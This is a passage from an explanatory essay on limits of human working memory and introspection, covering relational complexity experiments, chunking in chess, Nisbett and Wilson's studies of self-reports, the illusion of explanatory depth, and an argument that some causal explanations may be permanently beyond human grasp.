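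The academics were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and less confident too. On five-way interactions they did no better than chance. Some said they kept losing information. According to Halford's university, the University of Queensland (2005), one participant said of the four-way problems that "everything fell apart and I had to go back".

In an earlier survey with similar results, Halford and colleagues asked 30 academic staff and graduate students to name the most complex interaction they could interpret clearly and with confidence. Ten said two-way, 14 said three-way and six said four-way.

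The two studies count variables differently. In 1998, Halford and colleagues included the outcome, so a three-way interaction had four variables. The abstract of *How many variables can humans process?* leaves the outcome out, so a four-way interaction has four variables. Counting only the causes is clearer. People experienced with graphs of interactions can usually interpret three interacting causes, find four very hard, and cannot interpret five without further aid.

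Every added yes-or-no cause also doubles the number of bars needed to show all the combinations, from 8 for three causes to 32 for five, so some of the decline might come from having more to look at. But combining relations may also be difficult in itself, apart from the amount of material. In a small study, James Waltz, Barbara Knowlton and Keith Holyoak asked patients with brain damage to put people in order of height, using statements such as "Bob is taller than Fred". When each statement followed on from the last, patients with damage to the front of the brain were right more than 80% of the time. When the same number of statements came in a scrambled order, so that they had to consider two together, their accuracy fell to chance. Healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere still scored above 80%.

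### Taking one step at a time

People can get around the limit by segmentation, which means breaking a task into smaller steps and doing them one after another. In long multiplication, for example, each step involves only a few digits, so a child who has learned the procedure can multiply numbers of any length.

Sentences are easier to understand when people can work through them step by step. Halford and colleagues give the example "The boy the girl the man saw met slept." It is grammatical, but most people cannot work it out at first hearing, because they have to wait for the verbs and then decide all at once who saw, met and slept. "The man saw the girl who met the boy who slept" describes the same events and is easy, since listeners can deal with each event as it comes. When Glenda Andrews and Halford asked people to rate sentences of both kinds, they called a sentence incomprehensible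 only if it had four or five roles to fill, and nearly all the five-role sentences they rejected were of the first kind.

Designers of computer systems sometimes overlook this difference. *An alternative to the black box* describes a program that produces scheduling strategies as decision trees, sequences of questions such as whether the current job is late. Its designers cite the four-variable limit as a reason to allow no more than three variables after the first question. Short trees are probably easier to understand, but the limit does not imply that longer ones are incomprehensible, because a person using a tree answers one question at a time. The limit matters more to someone trying to understand how all the questions work together.

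Segmentation also requires a plan, and making the plan can be harder than carrying it out. Halford and colleagues borrow a puzzle from the educational psychologist John Sweller: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? The day before yesterday was two days ago, so five days after that is three days from now. If that is Friday, today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday. These steps are simple, but the puzzle is frustrating because people have to relate several of its parts before they can see which step to take first.

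A teacher can supply the plan, as schools do for long multiplication. In the tomato example, a person with a pencil can find the size of the four-way interaction by subtraction. Eight subtractions among the sixteen weights give the gains from fertiliser. Four more show how much watering changes each gain, two more compare the locations, and a last one compares the varieties. For the old variety, watering changes the gain by 3 outdoors and −3 in the greenhouse, a difference of 6. For the new variety the difference is −6, so the final answer is 12. A ten-year-old could do all fifteen subtractions correctly without understanding what the 12 means.

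### Chunking and its price

The other way round the limit is conceptual chunking, which means treating several related variables as one. Velocity is distance divided by time, which makes three variables. A driver who reads 60 km/h on a dial deals with only one. Halford and colleagues point out that the driver can then use the velocity in further reasoning. Acceleration is the change in velocity divided by the time it takes, and force is mass multiplied by acceleration:

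*F* = *M* × *A*.

This has only three variables. Without the chunks, the same law would be

*F* = *M* × (*s*₂/*t*₂ − *s*₁/*t*₁) ÷ *t*,

where *s*₁ and *t*₁ are the distance and time that give the first velocity, *s*₂ and *t*₂ give the second, and *t* is the time between them. That is seven variables, too many to consider together. Someone who has learned what velocity and acceleration are never needs to. In this way, people can build up very complex concepts while considering only a few variables at a time.

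A person who treats velocity as a single chunk cannot see how it depends on distance and time. To work out that a driver who has to go twice as far in half the time must go four times as fast, they have to unpack the chunk and consider all three variables again. The loss is temporary for someone who knows what the chunk contains. It also does no harm if the contents are irrelevant, as *Planning Following Stroke* notes, since a person who only wants to know the current speed does not need distance and time.

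Some chunks lose no information. A grower who plants only the old variety can ignore variety, because it never changes. Even the full tomato example has a short, completely accurate description. Fertiliser adds 4 kg if an odd number of these conditions are true: the plant is watered, it is in a greenhouse, and it is of the new variety. Otherwise it adds 1 kg. Anyone who notices this can predict all eight gains by counting. But real measurements are rarely so regular, and the rule doesn't explain why an odd number should matter.

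How much chunking leaves out of a causal explanation depends on whether the important causes are inside the chunks. A cyclist whose chain breaks can switch from thinking about the bicycle as a whole to thinking about links and sprockets, but only after learning about those parts, which takes more than knowing the word "bicycle".

### What chess players remember

The best-known evidence on chunks and expertise comes from chess. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon compared a master, a good amateur and a beginner. They showed each player a position from the middle of a real game for five seconds, then asked the player to reconstruct it on an empty board. After one look, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces stood in random places, all three remembered only a few, and the master had no advantage.

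The master therefore did not simply have a better memory. Chase and Simon thought he recognised familiar groups of pieces as chunks. They identified the groups by the pauses between placing one piece and the next. Players tended to put down several related pieces in quick succession, then pause for more than two seconds before starting another group. The master's groups were larger than those of the other two players, but he also remembered more of them, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that everyone can hold the same number of chunks.

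Fernand Gobet and Simon later revised both findings. In *Recall of Rapidly Presented Random Chess Positions Is a Function of Skill* (1996), they reviewed experiments in which players saw random positions for three to ten seconds. Strong players generally remembered slightly more than weak ones, though the difference was much smaller than for real positions. A likely reason is that a few familiar patterns appear by chance even on a random board, and strong players know more patterns. Chase and Simon tested only three players, so they could easily have missed such a small effect.

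In *Expert Chess Memory* (1998), Gobet and Simon repeated the original experiment with more players, who moved the pieces on a computer screen. The two-second pauses appeared again, but the masters' chunks were much larger than in 1973. The master in the earlier experiment may have paused because a hand can hold only a few real pieces, which would have made one large chunk look like several small ones. Gobet and Simon also concluded that masters know templates, which are large patterns with a fixed core and slots that they can quickly fill to suit the position. Larger chunks help explain how a master can remember so much with an ordinary working memory.

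Chess players also learn which moves suit which patterns, so their chunks help them to act as well as to remember. Other kinds of expertise seem to work similarly. A doctor may recognise a set of symptoms as one disease, and an electrician may see a group of components as one amplifier. But an expert who faces a new kind of system has few useful chunks for it, much like the master with the random boards.

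### Disputes over how to count

In a commentary on the 1998 paper, Sweller objected that it is hard to say how complex a problem is if experts can treat many variables as one. Distance, speed and time are three variables for a typical student, but more for a beginner who has yet to learn what the words mean, and fewer for an expert. Sweller also cited research in which puzzles with identical logical structure differed in difficulty by a factor of up to 16, depending on the story used to present them.

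Halford, Wilson and Phillips replied in *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective When Assessments Are Based on Actual Cognitive Processes* that puzzles with the same structure can still require different mental steps. If Sunday is day 1 and Friday is day 6, the puzzle about the days of the week becomes the equation *x* + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6. Most adults can solve the equation easily because they have learned to simplify such equations one operation at a time. They have no similar routine for days of the week, so they have to devise a plan. This answers Sweller's objection well, but it makes the theory harder to apply, because researchers cannot tell how complex a problem is for a given person until they know how that person solves it.

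The psychologist Juan Pascual-Leone went further and complained that chunking and segmentation were loopholes. Whenever people solved a problem that should have been too complex for them, Halford and colleagues could say that they must have simplified it. He also thought that a proportion such as 4/8 = 12/24 should count as six units, because a person has to consider the two ratios as well as the four numbers. Halford and colleagues replied that there is a clear rule about when people can simplify. People cannot deal with pieces of information one at a time if the meaning of each depends on the others. A person can work out that 4/8 and 12/24 both equal 0.5 and then compare the two, but has to understand the relation among all four numbers to see why that procedure is valid. They added that, in several areas, their method had predicted which problems would be hard before anyone had tested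 them. Successful predictions are the best answer to Pascual-Leone's complaint, provided that the researchers worked out the steps without knowing the results.

Margaret Chalmers and Brendan McGonigle objected that people mostly reason about one relation at a time, and that this is an efficient way to think. A later experiment partly supports them. Du and Sun (2022), in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, gave 220 students sets of statements such as B < G, G > K and B < K, and asked them to put the letters in order without making notes. The students averaged 9.66 out of 10 with three letters and 9.52 with four. They had unlimited time and could place the letters one by one, which may explain why they scored so high even if four variables are close to the limit.

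Halford and colleagues agreed with much of this in their reply. They too thought that people consider no more variables together than they have to, and that some problems require considering several together. "John is smarter than Stan" shows only that John ranks first or second of three people, and "Tom is smarter than John" shows only that John ranks second or third. One has to combine the two statements to tell that John ranks second. The four-variable limit therefore applies to problems whose parts interact, and has little bearing on long problems that a person can solve in small steps.

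Besides relational complexity, the amount people have to remember can also make a problem hard. *Constructivist developmental theory is needed in developmental neuroscience* points out that people may have to keep facts in mind for later steps, even if those facts do not interact with the current one. Remembering an earlier result while comparing three causes is harder than only comparing the causes.

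### Notes, diagrams and notation

Written notes are the obvious remedy for that last problem, and physical objects can also help. Researchers presented statements about order to children one at a time and let them arrange blocks as they went, so the children never had to consider more than one relation at once. Halford and colleagues report in their reply that the children did much better this way than when they had to combine the statements in their heads.

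Diagrams can also reduce the searching a reader has to do and show some relations directly that would otherwise take reasoning to work out. Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon, in *Why a Diagram Is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (1987), compared a written description of a pulley system with a drawing of it. The two can contain the same information, but a reader of the description may have to search the whole list of sentences to find what a rope is attached to, while in the drawing the next part is right beside the rope.

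Jiajie Zhang and Donald Norman, in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks* (1994), showed that the physical properties of objects can also enforce some of a problem's rules, so people don't have to remember them. They used versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move objects of different sizes between three places under certain rules. In one version the objects were balls, and people had to remember all the rules. In another they were full cups of coffee, and putting a small cup on top of a larger one would have spilled the coffee. People solved the puzzle faster and made fewer mistakes with the cups, although the two versions had the same logical structure.

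How much a diagram helps depends on its form and on how well the reader knows how to read it. In *Gestalt laws of perceptual organisation and graph comprehension* (2012), undergraduates thought aloud while interpreting graphs of two interacting causes. Those given line graphs were more likely to misinterpret the data than those given bar graphs of the same data. Peebles and Ali (2015), in *Expert interpretation of bar and line graphs*, repeated the comparison with expert graph users, who did equally well with both, presumably because they had learned what to look for in either format.

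Notes and diagrams help less when the difficulty lies in combining the information. The academics in the 2005 experiment had the graphs in front of them, so they did not need to remember the height of any bar. They still failed on five-way interactions, which required them to relate the difference between one pair of bars to other differences, and those to others again. Du and Sun's students, who also had their statements in front of them, did very well because they could add one letter at a time to the order they had worked out so far.

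Notation can sometimes turn a problem of the first kind into one of the second, as in the fifteen subtractions for the tomatoes and in algebra. Halford went further than the experiment supports when, announcing the 2005 results, he told the University of Queensland that people would not be able to understand a world with five dimensions. Mathematicians routinely prove theorems about five-dimensional spaces, using symbols they can manipulate a few at a time, though they probably cannot picture such a space the way they can picture a room. Some philosophers argue that such aids remove every limit on what people can understand. Whether they are right depends on whether following a proof in small steps counts as understanding it.

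### Leaving causes out

People who cannot chunk a problem, split it up or write it down can still solve a simpler problem instead. Halford and colleagues compare them to a researcher who runs an experiment with three causes but analyses only two at a time, and so finds most of what is in the data but misses the three-way interaction. People who simplify will also be right most of the time, which makes it hard for them to notice what they have missed. Halford told the University of Queensland that simplifying was more serious than giving up, because a worker who leaves something out may then make the wrong decision. He thought the danger was greatest under time pressure and in unusual combinations of circumstances, such as when fighting large fires.

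There is good evidence that people leave out causes even in fairly simple problems. Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman, in *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* (2010), asked medical professionals to judge how likely a patient with a certain mental disorder was to have a certain symptom. Other conditions can cause the same symptom, and this should raise the estimate. If the disorder produces the symptom in 60% of cases, and other causes would produce it in half of the remaining 40%, the right answer is

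0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%.

When reasoning from the disorder to the symptom, the professionals tended to answer as though the disorder were the only possible cause, but they considered other causes when reasoning from the symptom to the disorder. Undergraduates made the same mistake with other kinds of material. The problem has few variables, so a strict capacity limit is unlikely to be the reason. People seem to leave out causes that the question does not bring to mind, even when they could have considered them.

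A classic study of medical judgment by Paul Hoffman, Paul Slovic and Leonard Rorer (1968) examined whether the importance radiologists gave to one sign of disease depended on the other signs. Nine radiologists judged how likely stomach ulcers were to be malignant, based on whether each of seven signs was present. There was little evidence of such interactions. Even for the radiologist whose judgments showed the most interaction, the largest single interaction accounted for only about 3% of the variation. Adding up the separate effects of the signs predicted most of what the radiologists said. This does not prove that they ignored interactions, because a simple sum can closely match the results of more complicated reasoning.

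## What people cannot observe in their own thinking

Asking the radiologists may not reveal whether they took combinations of signs into account. People often do not know how they reached a judgment, and their answers can be confident but wrong. They lose awareness of some mental steps with practice and were never able to observe others.

### How practice hides the steps of a skill

The volunteers in Shiffrin and Schneider's letter-search experiment practised until they no longer noticed themselves rehearsing the letters. Practice does not always have this effect. In earlier experiments, the same researchers had people memorize one to four characters and look for them in displays of up to four. In some conditions, the targets and distractors were always of different kinds, such as digits among consonants. In others, a letter could be a target on one trial and a distractor on the next.

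When letters switched roles like this, people did worse the more characters they had to memorize and the more each display contained. Shiffrin and Schneider explained this as a controlled search, in which the person compares one memorized letter with each letter on display before moving on to the next memorized letter. Each comparison takes time, and four memorized letters and two on display can require eight comparisons before the next display arrives. When targets and distractors kept their roles, the number of characters made almost no difference, and even the hardest condition was easier than the easiest one with switching. People apparently no longer had to compare characters one at a time, because a target now attracted their attention automatically.

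The later experiment with letters shows roughly how much time this saves. After 1,500 trials, the researchers shortened each display from 200 to 120 milliseconds, and 600 trials later the volunteers were catching about 82% of the targets. Shiffrin and Schneider estimated that volunteers using a controlled search would have needed displays of 600 to 800 milliseconds to do as well. When the researchers then swapped the targets and distractors, the volunteers reported that they tried various methods and went back to rehearsing the letters, until that rehearsal faded too.

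A practised searcher can still report the result, that one of the letters was there. An expert explaining such a skill may need to reconstruct the steps, perhaps by remembering how they first learned it, and may end up describing what a beginner does.

### Controlling a system without being able to describe it

Shiffrin and Schneider told their volunteers what to look for. People who learn by trial and error may never have had any instructions to forget. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, examined this kind of learning with simulated systems, the best known of which is a sugar factory. The player chooses how many workers to employ on each turn and tries to keep production at a target. The computer works out production from the rule

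*P*ₜ = 2*W*ₜ − *P*ₜ₋₁,

where *P*ₜ is the new output in thousands of tons, *W*ₜ is the number of workers in hundreds, and *P*ₜ₋₁ is the previous output. Both quantities stay between 1 and 12, and on about two-thirds of turns the computer also moves the output up or down by 1 at random. The same 800 workers therefore produce about 11,000 tons if the last output was 5,000, but only about 7,000 if it was 9,000. The rule has just three variables, so a player could easily hold it in mind if somebody stated it. The difficulty is in discovering it.

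Practice made people significantly better at controlling such systems but no better at answering written questions about them. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control. Instruction did help people control the system if they also had to talk through what they were doing, although talking without instruction made no difference. Broadbent and his colleagues inferred that people have two ways of learning. One is selective and effortful, and people can report what they learn from it. The other passively accumulates information about which events go together.

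Berry and Broadbent also found that people who were better at controlling the system tended to be worse at answering the questions. Nine of the ten correlations they calculated between the two abilities were negative. Only one of the ten was statistically significant by itself, but the average of all ten was also significant.

Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, proposed a simpler explanation for this pattern. Players who soon reach the target and stay there see only a small part of how the factory behaves, while poor players see more of it and so come across more of the answers. In a first experiment, 38 students played 60 turns each. During the second half, students who met more combinations of output and workforce spent fewer turns on target (a correlation of −0.40) and later answered more questions correctly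 (0.37).

A second experiment, with 81 students, gave the explanation only partial support. Students who had to aim at three targets in turn met more combinations than those with a single target, about 40 compared with 31. If the explanation were complete, they would have answered more questions correctly, but they averaged 8.2 out of 24 while the others averaged 9.7. What students had seen clearly affected their answers, but other things did too.

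The negative correlations are therefore weak evidence that learning to control a system hinders people from learning to describe it. The separate effects of practice and instruction are better evidence that people can learn to use a system without learning to explain it. But people may know more than they show on a questionnaire, especially if its questions cover situations they never faced.

### What perception leaves out

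People cannot observe most of the steps involved in seeing and hearing. For example, they judge distance partly from the way parallel lines seem to converge, but the social psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) remark in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that it would be absurd to ask anyone how much they had relied on this cue.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave an influential account of such processes in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He argued that perception depends on modules, which are mental systems that each handle one kind of input, such as speech or visual shapes. Modules work fast, and people cannot choose to switch them off. For example, someone who hears a sentence in their own language cannot help hearing it as words.

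Modules also use very little of what a person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the fins at their ends point in different directions. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. The rest of the mind also gets little more from a module than its result. When someone looks at a cup, a visual module may work out where the edges are, then the surfaces, then the shape, but the person can't observe these steps.

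In their theory of attention, the psychologists Treisman and Gelade proposed that people register simple features, such as colours, automatically and across the whole visual field at once, and identify objects only afterwards, with focused attention. An impression can therefore feel immediate even if it comes late in the process. People may be aware of only the final outcome, though Treisman and Gelade presented this only as a logical possibility.

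Researchers also disagree about how far thought can influence perception, as *Inferential Integrity and Attention* (Montemayor, 2019) describes. Their debate is mostly about what information goes into perception. Even if people's expectations do affect what they see, they may not be able to observe this happening.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this lack of access central to his theory of consciousness. In *Précis*, a summary of his book *Being No One*, Metzinger (2005) calls an experience transparent when attention cannot reach the earlier stages of processing that produced it. For example, a reader holding a sheet of paper experiences the paper but none of the brain activity behind the experience. Metzinger thinks transparency comes in degrees. Seeing is usually fully transparent, so people seem to be in direct contact with the world. Deliberate thought is much less transparent,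 and people can recognise their thoughts as their own constructions, which might be mistaken. He suggests that hiding the earlier stages is useful because it leaves the brain with less to process.

Metzinger's wider theory, which includes the claim that there is no such thing as a self, is far more controversial than this point about attention. He says that people cannot attend to the early stages of their own vision, but he does not deny that they can know about them in theory. A student can learn from a textbook how the eye and brain detect edges, and will still not notice it happening.

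### The reasons people give for their choices

Most people will readily explain why they chose a coat or dislike a colleague, though few claim to know how they judge distance. Nisbett and Wilson tested such explanations by changing one thing in a situation, measuring its effect, and asking people what had influenced them.

In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known study, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly. Position also affected the choices of 378 people who compared four different nightgowns. The researchers were not sure why position mattered, but suggested that people looked from left to right and put off deciding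 until they had seen the later items.

In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name the first example that came to mind from categories such as detergents. Memorizing the pairs doubled the frequency of related answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still remember the pairs, but hardly any gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

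Some of those reasons may well have been true. If 10% of students would have given the related answer anyway, the pairs account for only about half of the related answers. When the researchers asked directly, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect, but they seemed unable to tell which answers were affected. For some answers, nobody reported an influence, and for others, the number who did was up to 2.4 times the number whom the pairs had probably influenced.

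People can also get cause and effect the wrong way round. Students watched one of two versions of an interview with a teacher, who behaved warmly in one and coldly in the other. Most who saw the cold version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating, while most who saw the warm version found them attractive, although they were essentially the same in both. The students who saw the cold version said that these features had made them dislike the teacher, when in fact their dislike of him had made the features seem worse.

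People also name causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving out the description made no detectable difference to how strongly the scene affected readers, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact.

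Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions by judging which causes are plausible, much as they would if asked about somebody else. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this idea in an experiment. Women read a long file about a job applicant and rated her on four qualities. Five details varied between readers, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee at her interview, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers then said how much each detail had influenced them. Other people, who never saw the file, predicted how such details would influence someone.

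| Quality rated | Correlation between readers' reports and outsiders' predictions | Correlation between readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Likeability | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, probably because everyone knows that good academic results are supposed to matter. But the outsiders' predictions were just as accurate for these ratings, with a correlation of 0.98 with the actual effects. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test of self-knowledge, in which people get credit for observing their own minds only if their reports are more accurate than an outsider's guesses.

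### What critics made of the findings

The job-application experiment is less conclusive than the table suggests. Each correlation is based on only five pairs of averages, one pair for each detail, and averages cannot show whether a particular reader knew what had influenced her. Critics who reanalysed the results found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own mental processes. They also complained that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly could not report.

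*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) develops a similar objection to the stocking study. It argues that the causes of a decision are different from the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. A shopper might accurately report feeling each pair in turn and finding the last one slightly smoother, without knowing that its position made it seem smoother. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it means that an accurate report can leave out a cause of the choice, and someone who wants to know why the shopper chose that pair needs to know about the position.

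Nisbett and Wilson raised several problems with their own evidence. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they did not want to look foolish. Nisbett and Wilson had also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They asked their questions seconds or minutes after the event, so their results do not show whether people could do better with coaching, or if someone interrupted them at the right moment.

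People do sometimes know what influenced them. Someone who dislikes a stranger for hitting them can correctly say why, because the cause is both obvious and plausible. Professionals also have partial insight into their judgments. In studies of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, the importance they said they gave each piece of information differed seriously from its actual importance, but the two usually agreed to some extent. Nisbett and Wilson attributed the agreement to training, since these professionals had learned explicit rules about what ought to count. If so, the radiologists' own accounts might have described what they had learned in medical school better than how they judged the X-rays.

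### Devices that people think they understand

People also misjudge how well they understand the things around them. Wilson and Keil (1998), in *The Shadows and Shallows of Explanation*, point out that most drivers can predict that their car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain why in any detail.

Frank Keil and Leonid Rozenblit tested this observation in an experiment published in 2002. They taught people to rate their understanding from 1 to 7, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. The participants then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers, and wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. Next they answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards, and read an expert's explanation.

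People's ratings of their own understanding fell after they tried to write an explanation, and fell further after the question. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) cites an estimate of the effect from two of the original studies: 0.49 standard deviations, or about half the typical spread of the ratings. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence cannot explain all of the effect.

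Other researchers have found the same illusion with everyday devices, natural processes and government policies. In *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, Mills and Keil (2004) tested 48 children from each of three school grades and found that the children also overestimated what they could explain. Education doesn't necessarily help, since graduates in one study overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field, but not everyday ones such as how Wi-Fi works.

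The illusion may arise partly because people answer an easier question than the one the researcher meant. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* notes that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect it and isn't interested in radio waves. Likewise, cyclists may rate their understanding of gears highly because they can use them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also mistake information they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system for their own knowledge. In that case, they are confusing an explanation they hold with one they would have to take on trust.

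It is less clear what people learn when they try to explain something and fail. They might discover a particular gap, such as not knowing what joins the teeth of a zip, or they might lose confidence in their understanding more generally. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that explaining one thing also exposes the illusion for unrelated things, so some of the fall in ratings may reflect a more general loss of confidence.

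Gaviria and Corredor tested whether a busy working memory makes the illusion worse. They analysed results from 255 students who rated their understanding of events in their country's history while doing either a demanding or an easy memory task. Task difficulty had no direct effect on the illusion. Students who did worse on the memory task showed a larger illusion, but the researchers found this in an exploratory analysis after their main predictions failed, so it needs confirmation.

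Anyone assessing an explanation needs to test people's understanding as well as ask them to rate it. A person who says they understand a machine should be able to describe the steps by which it works, or predict what will happen when a part fails.

### Finding causes without introspection

Introspection is a poor source of causes, but experiments can often find the ones it misses. Nisbett and Wilson could tell that the shoppers were wrong only because they had counted the choices. Shiffrin and Schneider inferred that people were comparing letters one at a time from how accuracy fell as the number of letters rose, and Buchner and colleagues had a computer record of every turn in the sugar factory.

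Nisbett and Wilson found what influenced people by comparing what they did in different conditions, so they did not need better insight than the people they studied. Most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect, and many that they expected to be irrelevant mattered. They discovered the effect of the garments' position by accident, during a failed attempt to influence people with the garments' smell.

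Scientists can also overestimate how well they understand something. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends preregistration and formal modelling as precautions. In preregistration, researchers publish their predictions and methods before collecting data, so that they cannot later persuade themselves that they expected the result. In formal modelling, they state a theory as mathematics or a computer program. This helps expose missing steps that can go unnoticed in a verbal theory, because a program with a missing step will usually fail to run or give the wrong output.

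People have already explained many mental processes that nobody can observe in themselves. The limits of introspection are therefore not enough to show that certain explanations are permanently beyond human minds, although some philosophers use them to argue this.

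## The argument that some causal explanations are permanently out of reach

If people can hold only a few parts of an explanation in mind, some explanations may be too big for anyone ever to grasp. That would be one form of cognitive closure, the thesis that some truths or explanations are permanently beyond human minds. The philosophers best known for defending this thesis, Colin McGinn, Noam Chomsky and Jerry Fodor, start from the fact that the mind is a natural thing with a definite structure, not from limits on working memory. The case from attention and memory is mostly scattered across a forum post, an engineering paper and a few remarks by scientists, so the full argument has to be assembled.

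### Writers who come close

The most direct version of this argument is *The Working Memory Hypothesis re: Intellectual Progress*, a draft posted on an internet forum. Its author suggests that people create new concepts by combining old ones, all of which they must hold in mind at once. The draft puts the limit at four to seven chunks, or perhaps ten with a whiteboard, though the author admits ten is a guess. On this view, nobody can invent an idea with 30 parts that must be considered at once.

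The author then takes much of this back, because people can grasp the 30-part idea once somebody finds a way to chunk it into fewer parts. The author calls this work distillation and recommends doing more of it. The author also recommends putting specialists in the same building, as Bell Labs did, so that they can question one another until each can think of the others' ideas as single chunks.

Kopetz (2013), in *System-of-Systems Complexity*, starts from similar figures. He argues that because people cannot handle relations among more than four variables, engineers should describe a large system through a hierarchy of models, each small enough to understand. The astronomer Martin Rees, quoted in Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite*, is more pessimistic. He warns that science may reach the limits of what brains can grasp, and may reach them first in studying very complex systems such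 as brains. He doesn't say which feature of the brain would impose the limit. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) argues that people could never fully comprehend how human cognition turns inputs into outputs, but it bases this on a theorem from computer science rather than on limits of memory.

### The premises

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

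1. To grasp an explanation, a person has to hold its parts and their relations in mind together, directly or as chunks.
2. A person can hold only about four parts or chunks at once, and that number is fixed.
3. People form chunks through processes they cannot inspect, so they cannot produce a chunk to order.
4. Some systems depend on more interacting parts than a person can hold, and do not divide into groups that a person could take one at a time.
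5. Therefore nobody will ever grasp a faithful explanation of those systems.

One objection to this account of grasping is that a mathematician may understand a long proof without ever having all of it in mind, because she can reconstruct any step on request. But a child who subtracts the tomato yields correctly can also reproduce every step, with no idea what the answer means. Unlike the child, the mathematician has an outline of how the steps fit together, and she has to be able to hold that outline in mind. So the premise still holds if "parts" can mean the parts of an outline.

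The premise about chunks is the weakest. People can learn without observing how they learn, as chess masters show, and they build some chunks deliberately. The hidden processes do make chunks harder to check, because an expert who cannot report what went into a chunk may not notice that it leaves out an important cause. We can therefore doubt whether people have grasped a faithful explanation, but this doesn't show that the explanation is out of reach.

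The argument needs a stronger claim to rule out chunking as a solution, namely that every way of grouping the parts into a few chunks leaves out a relation that matters. This claim is about the system rather than the mind, so the argument depends almost entirely on the premise about indivisible systems.

### Large systems and indivisible ones

Size alone does not put a system beyond understanding. Suppose a person can consider four parts together, and each part divides into four smaller ones, and so on. Ten levels down there are 4¹⁰ parts, or about a million, and fifteen levels down there are 4¹⁵, or about a billion. Nobody could picture all of them at once, but a person could reach any one of them in fifteen steps and hold a complete account at every level on the way. Kopetz recommends this sort of hierarchy.

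When parts deep inside one group interact with parts deep inside another, the simple upper-level account is wrong. For an extreme case, imagine a lamp with ten switches. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to set them, and for each one the builder tosses a coin to decide whether the lamp is on or off. There is almost certainly no rule for this lamp that is much shorter than the full list, because what any switch does depends on the other nine. A memory champion who can memorize 4.9 binary digits per second could learn the list in under four minutes, but could still predict the lamp only by recalling the entry for each setting.

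The conclusion follows for this lamp, because any account of how the switches together determine the light is too large for people to hold in mind. They can still explain why the lamp has no pattern, by citing the coin, and predict what it will do by consulting the list.

Real systems are rarely that disorderly, and the number of parts also depends on what somebody wants to know. *Does cybernetics understand complexity?* (2018) quotes Ross Ashby, a pioneer of the study of control systems, on this point. A brain is vastly complicated to a neurophysiologist, who sees a mass of fibres and enzymes, but simple to a butcher, who only has to tell it from about 30 other meats, which takes log₂ 30, or roughly five bits. Ashby thought this was the only workable way to measure complexity. If he was right, it makes little sense to call a brain or an economy ungraspable without specifying the question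 being asked about it. Someone defending the argument can accept this, because the argument needs only one worthwhile question with an indivisible answer.

For a given question about a system, some ways of grouping the parts leave out nothing relevant to the answer. Let *m* be the largest number of parts that a person has to consider together at any level, under whichever of these groupings makes that number smallest. Let *k* be the number of parts that a person can hold in mind at once. According to the argument, the explanation is within reach if *m* ≤ *k* and out of reach otherwise. Nobody knows *m* for most systems that people care about, and failing to find a good grouping does not show that none exists.

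### Is the capacity fixed?

The value of *k* seems hard to change, since training hardly raises it outside the practised task. Miller and Buschman (2015), in *Working Memory Capacity*, suggest that the brain links neurons into temporary networks by making them oscillate together, and that this mechanism inherently limits how many things a person can have in mind. If they are right, the limit comes with the same mechanism that makes thought flexible, and no exercise will remove it.

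Comparisons with other species suggest that the limit on human working memory could have been different. According to *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (2021), some non-human primates can briefly remember more items than people can. This is disputed, because people who practised one such task caught up with the apes. Even if these primates do remember more, they have no mathematics or literature, so a larger working memory does not by itself bring better explanations. The paper also describes a hypothesis that the human limit was useful because it pushed people towards language and other tools for building large ideas out of small ones.

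So the premise is reasonable for brains as they are now. It says nothing about brains that somebody has altered.

### Missing concepts

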